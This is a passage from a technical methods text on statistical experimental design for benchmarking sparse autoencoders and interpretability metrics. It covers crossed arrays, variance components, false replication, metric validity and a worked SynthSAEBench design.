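An experimenter could also spread out the runs by choosing all settings at random, instead of using corners and fractions. Random sampling is simple and works with any number of factors. With 60 random runs, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% of combinations is $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$, regardless of the number of factors. That may be enough for tuning an SAE.

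Random sampling is inefficient for estimating effects. With $N$ runs at the corners, the variance of each estimated coefficient is $\sigma^2/N$. If the settings are instead sampled uniformly between −1 and +1, the average of $x_1^2$ is 1/3 and the average of $x_1^2x_2^2$ is 1/9. The variance is therefore about three times as large for a linear coefficient and nine times as large for an interaction, so 16 runs at the corners estimate an interaction about as precisely as 144 random ones.

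Random settings are also correlated by chance. In 16 random runs, the correlation between two factors is typically around 0.25, positive or negative, so their effects are partly mixed. The runs also tend to clump, although the chapter *Space-filling Design* notes that purely random designs can be good in some cases. Random runs rarely reach the corners of the design space. With five factors, only 0.03% of random settings have every factor in the top or bottom tenth of its range, so random sampling is a poor way to find a failure that requires several extreme conditions at once.

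These disadvantages shrink when runs take little compute and noise is low, as an experiment by Zaher and colleagues shows. They generated 150 synthetic data sets with points on curved surfaces, choosing each surface's number of dimensions and its curvature at random and independently. With 150 random settings, the chance correlation between these two properties is typically only about 0.08. They then trained SAEs of five widths on each data set.

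Separating dimension from curvature is useful because the two tend to rise together in the layers of Gemma 2 9B.

| Share of variance explained by | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width exponent, Gemma layers | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Width exponent, synthetic data | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at the largest width, synthetic data | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

In Gemma, dimension and curvature each explain most of the variation on their own, so these data can't be used to tell which one matters. In the synthetic data, the shares they explain separately nearly add up to the share they explain together, so their effects can be told apart. Dimension mainly affects how fast the error falls as width increases, while curvature mainly affects how much error remains at the largest width.

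A central composite design for these two factors would need only nine distinct data sets instead of 150. However, the shares for the synthetic data apply only to surfaces with at least seven dimensions, and that cut-off would have been hard to place with only three or five levels of dimension.

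## When the best method depends on the data

A response surface can show which settings give an SAE its best score. Of those settings, someone who trains SAEs on a language model can choose only the SAE's type, width and L0, because the sparsity, superposition, magnitude noise and hierarchy of the model's features are fixed. *Robust parameter design* is a way to look for choices that work well across conditions the user cannot control.

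Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese quality expert, popularised the approach. He called the settings a manufacturer can choose *control factors*, and the conditions that vary in production or use *noise factors*. Experimenters can still set the noise factors during an experiment, as Minitab's *What is the signal-to-noise ratio in a Taguchi design?* explains. Synthetic data let SAE researchers do the same with the properties of the data, which are their noise factors. *Data factors* is a clearer name for these properties, since magnitude noise is only one of them.

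### How a choice can reduce sensitivity

Suppose that the factory in the spring example can set its oven temperature $x$ but cannot keep the quench temperature $z$ constant. With both coded as −1 or +1, the share of acceptable springs is

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_x x + \beta_z z + \beta_{xz}\, xz.$$

Raising the quench temperature from the lower to the higher level changes $y$ by $2(\beta_z + \beta_{xz}x)$. The oven setting affects this change only if the interaction $\beta_{xz}$ is not zero. Here $\beta_z = 0.75$ and $\beta_{xz} = 5$, so the change is −8.5 points with the cooler oven and +11.5 with the hotter one. The hotter oven is the better choice because it produces more acceptable springs at both quench temperatures, even though its results are more sensitive to quench temperature.

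For two SAE types A and B, the quantity to study is the difference between their scores on data with properties $z$:

$$\Delta(z) = y_A(z) - y_B(z).$$

Data effects that are the same for both SAE types cancel out of $\Delta$. Only interactions between SAE type and data change $\Delta$, and the better type switches where $\Delta$ crosses zero.

### Crossed and combined arrays

Taguchi's experiments combine two designs in a *crossed array*. An *inner array* lists combinations of the control factors, an *outer array* lists combinations of the noise factors, and the experimenter runs the whole outer array for every row of the inner one. With an eight-row inner array for six control factors and a four-row outer array for three noise factors, the experiment takes 32 runs. According to *Use of indicator functions to enumerate cross-array designs without direct product structure* (2022), the main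 benefit of a crossed array is that the experimenter can estimate all the interactions between control factors and noise factors.

The drawback is that the inner array is usually a small fraction of the full factorial design, so interactions between control factors are aliased with main effects. Later statisticians therefore proposed a *combined array*, a single fractional design for all the factors. Li describes its advantage as flexibility, since the experimenter can choose which effects to give up. For the same nine factors in 32 runs, a combined array can have resolution IV, which means no main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction.

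In *An experiment to compare the combined array and the product array*, Kunert, Auer and colleagues ran both designs on the same process, in which a roller shapes a spinning metal sheet into a cup. They wanted the cup's wall to thin as little as possible, whatever the alloy, heat treatment and exact end point of the tool's path. In the crossed (product) array, they calculated the variance over the four noise conditions for each row of control settings. One shape of tool path gave variances of 0.13 to 0.22, and the other gave 0.35 to 1.10. The combined array suggested the opposite effect. A further 32 runs confirmed the crossed array's result, with variances of 0.12 to 0.23 for the first shape and 0.33 to 0.97 for the second.

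The combined array gave better results for the average. In the crossed array, an interaction between two control factors had looked like a large effect of a third. The combined array showed that this third factor had no main effect. At the settings chosen from the crossed array, the predicted thinning was 1.71, but two confirmation tests gave 2.15 and 2.28.

Kunert and colleagues think that several small interactions, some among three factors, produced the difference in variance. Each was too small to detect separately, but a direct measurement of the variance captured their total effect. Li tested this idea by simulating 10,000 systems with interactions as common as in published experiments, and another 10,000 with practically no three-factor interactions. The table shows how much each plan reduced the variance on average.

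| Plan | Runs | Typical interactions | Negligible three-factor interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined array, better of two versions | 32 | 24% | 38% |
| Crossed array, fitting interactions | 32 | 30% | 56% |
| Crossed array, measuring variance directly | 32 | 39% | 50% |
| Crossed array, testing both recommendations | About 40 | 51% | 57% |
| Adaptive one-at-a-time changes, each with the full outer array | 28 | 55% | 54% |

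The crossed array did better in both cases, but the simulation left out the average response, on which the combined array did better in the metal-forming experiment. For comparing SAE types, a crossed array also gives every type the same data, so $\Delta$ can be calculated in each cell without fitting a model. All the types in a cell could also train on one stream of samples, which could save a lot of time, since generating 200 million samples takes about 11 minutes at the rate Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report.

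### The dispute over signal-to-noise ratios

Taguchi summarised each row of a crossed array with a *signal-to-noise ratio*. One common version is the logarithm of the mean divided by the standard deviation. In the spring example, the mean divided by the standard deviation is 9.9 for the cooler oven and 10.2 for the hotter one. This measure rates the two ovens almost equally, although the average percentage of acceptable springs is 23 points higher in the hotter one. Taguchi's ratio for responses that should be as large as possible does favour the hotter oven, but it also merges average and spread into one number.

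León, Shoemaker and Kacker (1987), in *Performance Measures Independent of Adjustment*, pointed out that Taguchi's stated aim was different. He wanted to minimise the average squared distance from a target $T$, which for a response with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(y - T)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu - T)^2.$$

Minimising the loss is the same as maximising $\mu/\sigma$ if the process has an adjustment that multiplies every response by the same factor. The engineer can use it to move the mean to $T$, which changes the standard deviation to $T\sigma/\mu$ and leaves a loss of $T^2\sigma^2/\mu^2$. This loss is smallest when $\mu/\sigma$ is largest. Without such an adjustment, the settings with the highest $\mu/\sigma$ can have a higher loss than others.

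SAEs have no equivalent setting that multiplies every F1 score by the same amount, and a low but steady F1 is of little use. Researchers comparing SAEs should therefore report the average and the spread separately, along with the scores in individual cells.

### Comparing statistical methods in simulations

Statisticians often compare their methods on synthetic data, and they face the same problem as SAE researchers. Chipman and Bingham (2021), in *Let's practice what we preach*, recommend robust parameter design for these studies, with the choice of method as a control factor and the features of the population that generates the data as noise factors.

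The main example is a published comparison of four tests for the mean of a log-normal distribution when some measurements are known only to lie below a limit. Each test has left-tailed, right-tailed and two-tailed versions, for 12 options in total. The original researchers tried every option under 36 conditions, which combined three sample sizes, four shares of such measurements and three population standard deviations. For each of the 432 combinations, they simulated 1,000 data sets and counted how often the test rejected a true hypothesis, which should happen 5% of the time.

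Chipman and Bingham dropped one test because it performed so badly. The table gives the lowest and highest published rates, in per cent, for the other three tests across the 36 conditions.

| Test | Left-tailed | Right-tailed | Two-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised variable | 4.9 to 8.0 | 1.5 to 5.4 | 4.3 to 6.3 |
| Signed likelihood ratio | 3.3 to 5.2 | 3.9 to 7.7 | 4.0 to 6.2 |
| Modified likelihood ratio | 4.4 to 10.2 | 1.4 to 4.8 | 3.2 to 6.1 |

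The modified likelihood ratio test rejects too often when left-tailed and too rarely when right-tailed. These errors partly cancel, and the averages for each test and each tail are all close to 5%, so the main effects alone would make the choice of test seem unimportant. Two-tailed tests are fairly robust with any of the three methods. For a left-tailed test, the signed likelihood ratio is the safest of the three.

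Chipman and Bingham also split the variation among the remaining 324 cells into main effects and interactions. Based on the sums of squares in their table, the user's choices account for 57% of the variation, the data conditions alone for only 6%, and interactions between the two groups for 35%. Random error alone would probably produce about a quarter of that 35%. The same five effects were the largest in a smaller analysis of 72 cells, which used only the extreme levels of each data condition.

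In a second example, they compared two prediction methods, the lasso (a form of linear regression) and random forests (averages of many decision trees). They varied six properties of the data, such as sample size and noise strength. A full grid needs 64 data conditions, or 128 runs for the two methods, but they ran a quarter of it. They chose the fraction so that the interaction between method and each data property was not aliased with any other two-factor interaction. The interactions among the data properties were aliased in pairs, which matters less for choosing a method. A full grid gave the same six largest effects.

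The same plan would suit the six data settings of SynthSAEBench, with 16 cells and all five SAE types in each.

The lasso's accuracy varied more with the data than that of random forests, but the lasso was always more accurate. Chipman and Bingham had expected it to win because they generated the data from a linear model of the kind it fits. The lead of Matryoshka SAEs on SynthSAEBench could likewise depend on the hierarchy in its data. Matryoshka SAEs suit hierarchical features, about two thirds of the features in the default data belong to trees, and none of the published tests removes the hierarchy.

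### Matching Pursuit and superposition

Two of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's findings are interactions between SAE type and data. In the first, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance as superposition rose, while the other four types explained less. The MCC and F1 of the Matching Pursuit SAEs fell despite this improvement.

This interaction reverses the effect of superposition without changing which SAE type reconstructs best. Matching Pursuit already explains the most variance at the default setting, and more superposition widens its lead. On real models, where MCC and F1 are unavailable, a researcher who judged Matching Pursuit SAEs by reconstruction would think they cope best with strong superposition, when they are learning the features less well.

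Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap between features. When feature directions overlap more, it can more easily find a latent that fits what earlier latents left unexplained, even if the corresponding feature is absent. The extra latent improves reconstruction but counts as a false detection. The other types choose all their latents in a single pass, so they cannot search this way.

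Another of their tests gives some support to this mechanism. Raising all the firing probabilities together also creates more interference to exploit, because more features are active. When they did this, Matching Pursuit again explained more of the variance and the other types did not. However, they increased the SAEs' L0 in proportion, so Matching Pursuit also had more latents to fit with. The superposition test has a similar weakness, because a fixed number of directions covers more of a narrower space.

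### The L1 type and magnitude noise

In the second finding, the ranking changes. The standard L1 type performs poorly on the default data but has the best MCC of all five types at high magnitude noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that they are "not sure why this is".

They explain the rise in MCC by saying that occasional strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn. This applies to every type, so it cannot explain why the order of the types changes. For that, the L1 type would have to benefit more than the others, or be harmed less by something else that changes, which could be the loss of firings at this noise level.

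Without a mechanism to explain it, the result is a poor guide to other data. A researcher cannot tell whether the L1 type would also lead with noisy features in a wider space, or with noise that does not remove any firings. The result also applies only to MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report an L1 lead in F1, so the result does not support choosing the L1 type for detecting when features are active.

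An interaction can also come from the training procedure. Stronger correlation between features increased explained variance for every SAE type except Matryoshka, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the exception to latents that stopped firing. They found that an auxiliary loss designed for Matryoshka SAEs reduces this problem on the default data. If it did the same at high correlation, the interaction might shrink without changing the SAE type or the data.

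### Choosing by average, worst case or region

If one method leads in every condition, as the lasso did, the user can choose it. Otherwise the choice depends on how the user weighs the conditions. The following F1 scores are invented to show how much the weighting can matter. Suppose real data have both high superposition and high magnitude noise, as in the fourth column.

| Method (invented) | Both low | Only noise high | Only superposition high | Both high | Average | Worst |
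|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | **0.68** |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | **0.76** | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Method A has the highest average score, but on data that resemble the real data, it scores lowest and method C scores highest. Method B has the highest worst-case score.

Choosing the method with the best average uses all the results and is less affected by random error in any one cell. But a plain average gives equal weight to every cell the experimenter chose to run. Method A wins here because three of the four cells are conditions the user will never meet. Adding more easy conditions would increase its lead without making it any better on real data.

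Choosing by worst case protects a user who knows nothing about the real data, but a single extreme cell can decide the result. Suppose the experimenter adds a fifth cell, with conditions so severe that A scores 0.30, B scores 0.10 and C scores 0.20. Method A now has the best worst case, even if nobody expects to meet such data. A variant that compares each score with the best score in the same cell is less sensitive to one extreme cell. It still selects B, which is never more than 0.17 behind the best method in the original four cells, or 0.20 with the fifth, while A can be 0.26 behind and C 0.25.

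Choosing a method by region is best if the user knows which region their data is in. For SAEs, nobody knows this, and different models or layers may lie in different regions. A researcher who picks the region after seeing the scores could also justify almost any method they favour.

A rough probability may be enough, however. Let $w$ be the probability that the real data have both high superposition and high noise, with the rest divided equally among the other three conditions. Method A then has the highest expected score if $w$ is below 0.44, B if it is between 0.44 and 0.57, and C if it is higher. The plain average corresponds to $w = 0.25$. A user who is confident that $w$ is at least 0.6 can choose C. A user who knows only that $w$ is around 0.5 should choose B, whose expected score is at most 0.02 below that of the best method for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

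## Measurement noise, repeated runs and tests on real language models

A difference of 0.02 between two methods matters only if it would appear again when someone repeats the experiment. On synthetic data, a repeat can mean several things, because every score depends on four random draws:

- the *dictionary draw*, which gives the true features their directions;
- the *data draw*, which decides which features fire in each sample and how strongly;
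- the *training seed*, which sets the SAE's starting weights;
- the *scoring seed*, which covers random choices in computing the score, such as which samples to measure F1 on.

Each draw adds its own variance to the score, called a *variance component*. Suppose an experimenter draws $a$ dictionaries, generates $b$ datasets from each, trains $c$ SAEs on each dataset and scores each SAE $d$ times. The variance of the average score is

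$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dict}}}{a} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}}{ab} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{abc} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{score}}}{abcd}.$$

Only more dictionaries reduce the first term. In an invented example, scores vary between dictionaries with a standard deviation of 0.03 and between training seeds with one of 0.01, and the other two components are negligible. Twenty trainings then give very different precision depending on how the experimenter spends them:

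| Plan | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 dictionary, 20 training seeds | 0.030 |
| 4 dictionaries, 5 training seeds each | 0.015 |
| 20 dictionaries, 1 training seed each | 0.007 |

Someone who used the first plan and calculated the standard error from the spread of the 20 scores alone would get $0.01/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.002$, which is too small by a factor of more than ten.

### False replication

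*False replication* means treating repeats of one draw as repeats of another. This mistake is easy to make with Plascencia's grid of 3,300 SAEs. All of them use the same dictionary, and the 300 SAEs at each proportion of nested pairs also use the same dataset. The 20 starting points in a cell therefore measure variation between training runs, not between datasets. The experiment has eleven datasets for estimating the effect of nesting, one per level. The upper limit of 14% on the success rate in a cell applies only to new starting points on the same data.

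This probably doesn't change the main result, because recovery failed at all eleven levels and another 256 random directions in 64 dimensions would overlap about as much as these do. Smaller differences are less reliable. The size of the dictionary component probably depends on the number of features, because a score averaged over thousands of features should change less between dictionaries than one averaged over ten. Testing two dictionaries with a few training seeds each would give a first indication of the component's size.

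Repeats can also overlap by accident, as Morris, White and Crowther (2017) show in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*. If a programmer starts each simulated dataset one step further along the same sequence of random numbers, a dataset of four values shares three with the next. They recommend setting the seed once, at the beginning, and recording the random-number generator's state before each repeat.

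Statisticians often neglect the uncertainty that a limited number of repeats adds to their own simulation results. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one volume of a medical statistics journal, and 93 did not mention this uncertainty. Eighty-seven of the 100 articles stated the number of repeats, but only four of those justified it.

### Blocking and split plots

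*Blocking* removes some variation without more runs. In a field trial, an agronomist plants every variety in each strip of similar soil, so that good soil helps all varieties equally. For simulations, Morris and colleagues similarly recommend applying every method to the same datasets, as in a crossed array. Differences between datasets then cancel when comparing methods, except where a dataset suits one method better than another, so the experimenter still needs several datasets.

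Data properties belong to a whole dataset. An experimenter can train five SAE types on one dataset, but that dataset has only one level of sparsity. Similarly, a farmer can plant several crop varieties in one large plot but can only irrigate the plot as a whole. Statisticians call this a *split-plot* design, and the effects of its two kinds of factor are estimated with different precision.

Suppose an experimenter generates four datasets at each of two sparsity levels and trains each of five SAE types once on every dataset, for 40 trainings. As before, the standard deviation is 0.03 between datasets and 0.01 between trainings on one dataset.

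| Quantity | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Effect of sparsity, averaged over the five types | 0.021 |
| Change in one type's lead over another between the sparsity levels | 0.010 |
| Effect of sparsity, if one wrongly treats all 40 trainings as independent | 0.010 |

The second row is the interaction between SAE type and sparsity, which the design measures twice as precisely as the effect of sparsity itself. The last row shows that ignoring the structure would make the effect of sparsity look twice as certain as it is.

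For some data properties, the experimenter can use the dictionary as a block too. The generator can keep the same feature directions while it changes firing probabilities, magnitude noise or hierarchy, so differences between dictionaries largely cancel out when estimating those properties' effects. Plascencia followed this good practice by sharing a dictionary across nesting levels, but used only one block. Changing the number of dimensions requires new directions, so each level of superposition needs several dictionaries of its own.

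### How much a score changes when nothing else does

Scoring noise is small for MCC and F1, which an experimenter can measure on millions of samples. The scores available for real language models are noisier. Chanin audited SAEBench, a widely used collection of these scores, by running each score five times with different seeds on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

*Sparse probing* trains a classifier on the $k$ most informative latents to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text. A variant called sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the $N$ latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms recognition of that class more than of the others. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. SCR then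 switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. RAVEL tests whether latents can change one fact about a city or person without changing others.

Chanin turned the spread into a minimum reliable difference between two SAEs that have each been scored once. The difference between two independent scores has variance $2\sigma^2$, and the five runs provide only an estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so the 95% threshold uses the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom:

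$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

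At its usual setting of $N = 10$, TPP has a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.04, which is larger than the score.

Averaging $S$ scorings of each SAE lowers the threshold to $t_{0.025,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$. The paper gives the threshold as roughly $1.6s$ for three scorings and $1.0s$ for five, but the formula yields $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. Researchers who use the printed figures would count some differences as significant that are below the correct threshold.

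Even the correct threshold accounts only for scoring noise. It can show that two particular SAEs differ, but not that their types differ, because another training run of either type might score differently.

### Three training seeds and three winners

To measure that variation, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B that differed only in how many runs of latents each training step used. Each variant had three training seeds, and the analysis used nine snapshots from each training run. Every metric therefore has 108 scores from only 12 training runs.

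On nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds had a different best variant. This count is weak evidence against the metrics, and Chanin treats it as an illustration. If the best variant for each seed were chosen at random from the four, all three would differ with probability $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{4} = \frac{3}{8}$, or on about 13 metrics. On another nine metrics, all three seeds had the same best variant, compared with about two expected by chance. Most of those nine measure how well the SAE preserves the model's activations or predictions.

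The variance components are more informative. Chanin calculated what share of each metric's variance lies between variants, between training seeds and between snapshots of one run. He treated a between-variant share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that the variants differ, and seven metrics passed. That threshold comes from simulations in which all 108 scores are independent, but snapshots of one run are not, because they share a training seed. This is a mild case of false replication.

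The variation between seeds is a better basis for comparison. Each variant's average covers three seeds, so even if the variants were identical, their averages would differ by chance, with a variance about a third of that between seeds. The last column below, calculated from the published shares, is three times the variance of the variants' averages divided by the variance between seeds. If the variants are identical, this ratio should be near 1 and exceeds 4.1 only 5% of the time.

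| Metric | Between variants | Between seeds | Between snapshots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| SCR, $N = 20$ | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

RAVEL disentangle, one of the seven metrics that passed, fails here. The audit classes SCR with $N = 20$ as weak evidence of a difference, but here it shows none. The two sae-probes metrics still pass, as do the four basic reconstruction metrics, which hardly vary between seeds. This slightly strengthens the audit's broader conclusion that most of these metrics can't separate similar SAEs.

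The components also show how to improve the experiment. For sparse probing with $k = 1$, using nine seeds with three snapshots each, instead of three seeds with nine snapshots each, would reduce the variance of each variant's average by almost two thirds for the same number of scorings. The extra training would take about 72 GPU-hours, compared with the 500 to 650 GPU-hours it took to score the snapshots in the audit.

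### Whether the score measures quality

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested this on SynthSAEBench-16k with 35 SAEs, covering all five types at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. Chanin built synthetic versions of the tasks, such as detecting whether a feature or a combination of features is active, and calculated each score's rank correlation with MCC and F1. RAVEL and automated explanation scores need real text, so Chanin could not include them.

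| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined features, $k = 16$ | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

TPP and SCR fail as measures of SAE quality. At its usual setting, TPP is unrelated to MCC and falls as F1 rises. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but an artificial SAE with exactly the right features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents worse SAEs tend to score higher. On Gemma, both scores also fell during training when $N$ was 50 or more, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

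The correlations combine SAEs with different L0 levels, which makes them harder to interpret. As L0 rises, F1 falls for four of the five types, while MCC rises gradually or levels off. A score that depended only on L0 could therefore correlate positively with one and negatively with the other, as TPP does with $N = 500$. Calculating the correlations separately at each L0 could test this, since the 35 SAEs form a complete grid of type and L0.

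Sparse probing does best in this test, but it doesn't evaluate the SAE's decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE for Gemma, so that every latent pointed in the wrong direction, the sparse probing score stayed at 0.86. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 still scored 0.74.

### Interactions that belong to the metric

An invalid metric can create interactions that have nothing to do with the SAEs. Suppose SAE type A is better than type B by the same amount at two firing rates. If a metric rises with quality at the lower rate but falls with it at the higher one, A will outscore B at the lower rate but score worse than B at the higher one. The ranking would appear to reverse, and running more seeds would only make this false interaction more convincing.

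There is some sign of this in SCR. Chanin trained new SAEs on three altered versions of the data and recalculated the correlation between SCR with $N = 10$ and MCC:

| Data | Correlation of SCR with MCC |
|---|---|
| Magnitude noise 2.5 times as high | +0.90 |
| Default | +0.65 |
| Firing probabilities halved | +0.30 |
| Firing probabilities 1.5 times as high | −0.10 |

The evidence is limited because each altered version has only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. If the score were uninformative, the correlation across five SAEs would have a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance could account for much of the spread. Chanin considers the swing too large to be noise from the choice of tasks, but the choice of SAEs also adds noise. Using SCR to study how SAEs respond to firing rates would still be unwise. On synthetic data, the experimenter can use MCC and F1 directly instead.

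### Scores for automated explanations

The features of a real language model have fixed properties, but an experimenter can choose different texts, layers or models, or perturb the inputs and the scoring procedure.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did this for automated explanations. In this method, one language model reads texts that strongly activate a latent and describes what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict the latent's behaviour. It may estimate how strongly the latent fires (*simulation*), pick out the texts that activate it (*detection*) or judge whether marked words are the right ones (*fuzzing*). A fourth score, *purity*, measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that express the described concept.

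They varied the corpus, the draw of example texts, the model that writes the explanation, the wording of the explanation and the SAE type. The table gives the percentage of variance that they attribute to each factor, first for the small model Pythia-160M and then for the larger Apertus-8B.

| Score | Corpus (4) | Draw of texts (5) | Explaining model (2) | Wording (3) | SAE type (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
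| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

SAE type accounts for 0 to 15%, and the largest share always comes from the corpus, the draw or the wording. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers' scores may reflect the scoring procedure rather than the SAEs.

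The factors were not crossed. Each experiment changed one factor and kept the others at a default, and the statistical model has no interaction terms, so these data can't show whether the ranking of SAE types changes with the corpus. The percentages add up to about 100 within each row and model, which leaves no share for lasting differences between latents, although the published equation includes a term for them. Changing the corpus also changes the example texts and usually the explanation, so part of the corpus share is probably variation between draws.

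For each draw, the researchers picked ten texts at random from each latent's 100 strongest, so luck in the choice should average out over 239 latents. The published spreads imply that the average simulation score for Pythia should repeat to within about 0.02, but the five averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Something else must have changed between draws and affected many latents at once. For one latent, the five explanations were nearly identical while its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, and van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the texts used for scoring were responsible. Blocking, which here means scoring every SAE type on the same texts, might solve much of the problem, because a shift that affects all latents would largely cancel when SAE types are compared. Large variation between draws therefore does not by itself rule out such comparisons.

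The SAE type component is uncertain for a different reason. Each model had only one SAE of each type, and hundreds of latents from one training run can't be used to estimate how much results vary between runs. The three SAEs for Apertus also differed in sparsity. Their published figures imply that the number of latents active at a time (L0) was about 4,000 in the standard SAE and about 160 in each of the other two. The 15% for detection may therefore be due more to L0 than to type.

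A crossed experiment would be feasible. A single comparison of the three SAE types for Pythia took 3,665 calls to a language model. Repeating it for every combination of two corpora and two draws would take about 14,700 calls, fewer than the 23,665 in the published experiments on Pythia. The results would show whether the difference between types depends on the corpus or the draw. To separate the effect of type from chance variation in training, the experimenter would also need several SAEs of each type.

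### Circuits that change with the sample

Another branch of interpretability looks for *circuits*, small sets of connections inside a model that carry out a particular task. To measure a connection's importance, researchers replace its signal with the one from an altered input and see how much the output changes. They usually approximate this change to save time, average it over many inputs, and keep the most important connections.

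In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied how much the resulting circuits vary. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Across models and tasks, the average overlap was only 0.56 when they resampled the same inputs with replacement (*bootstrapping*), 0.79 when they used new datasets for the same task, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts.

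They applied these three changes separately, and also varied separately the strength of the noise used to alter the inputs. But they repeated the changes for most combinations of model and task, so their tables contain part of a crossed experiment. These are the overlaps for a task in which the model must work out who receives something in a short story:

| Change to the inputs | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Difference |
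|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| New datasets | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Méloux and colleagues report that circuits are less stable in larger models. On this task, the difference is clear under bootstrapping but barely present under the other two changes. In a grammar task, GPT-2's circuits were more stable under both of the changes tested, so the conclusion depends on the task and on what is varied. It also rests on three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of one Llama model, and taking a hundred bootstrap samples per model does not increase the number of models.

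Their test of the method's own settings mostly changes one setting at a time from a default, and a cell is missing where it would be useful. For a task about comparing years, they write that the overlap with a reference circuit fell to 0.086 after a change in both how they average importance and how they replace signals. The published figures for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fill three of the four cells:

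| | Signal replaced by its average | Signal replaced from an altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Importance summed over inputs | 1.000 | 0.571 |
| Median importance over inputs | not run | 0.086 |

If the effects were additive, the missing cell would be 1.000 + 0.086 − 0.571 = 0.515. Without running that cell, nobody can tell whether using the median always changes the circuit this much or does so only with altered inputs.

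In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied five aspects of the procedure together, for GPT-2 small on the same task. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. Méloux and colleagues report how much the circuits overlap, but not which settings make them differ. Comparing existing circuits that differ in only one setting may show how much each setting matters, and whether its effect depends on the others, without new runs.

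## A worked design and the published conclusions it could change

SynthSAEBench is fast enough for an experimenter to cross all five of its main data properties within a few days. The experiment below uses 16 combinations of their levels, plus a centre cell. On each, it trains the five SAE types that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared, to estimate how each property and each pair of properties changes the gaps between the SAE types.

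### Levels that keep the properties apart

| Property | Lower level | Upper level | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition: dimensions the features span | 768 | 384 | 543 |
| Data sparsity: data L0 | 24 | 48 | 34 |
| Magnitude noise: standard deviation of every feature's strength | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Hierarchy: number of default trees kept | 0 | 128 | 64 |
| Correlation within groups of 32 features | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

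The upper level is the one that should make recovery harder. Each range also has to avoid changing other properties by accident.

The design varies superposition by restricting the features to a 384-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional activation space in half of the cells. This raises the mean maximum cosine from 0.15 to about 0.21, while the SAEs keep the same size and train on the same 200 million samples.

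*Data sparsity.* The two levels multiply all firing probabilities by 0.7 and 1.4. The SAE's L0 is 18 at the first level, 35 at the second and 25 at the centre, which keeps it at about three quarters of the data's L0.

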